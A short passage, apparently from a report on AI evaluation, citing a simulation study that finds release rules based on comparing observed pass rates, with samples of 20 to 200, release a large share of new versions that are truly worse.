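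Simply comparing pass rates is riskier. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulates a rule that releases a new version if its observed pass rate is no more than three percentage points below the old version's. With samples of 20 to 200, the rule released 29% to 42% of the versions that were truly worse. A more careful statistical rule still released 22% to 35% of them.
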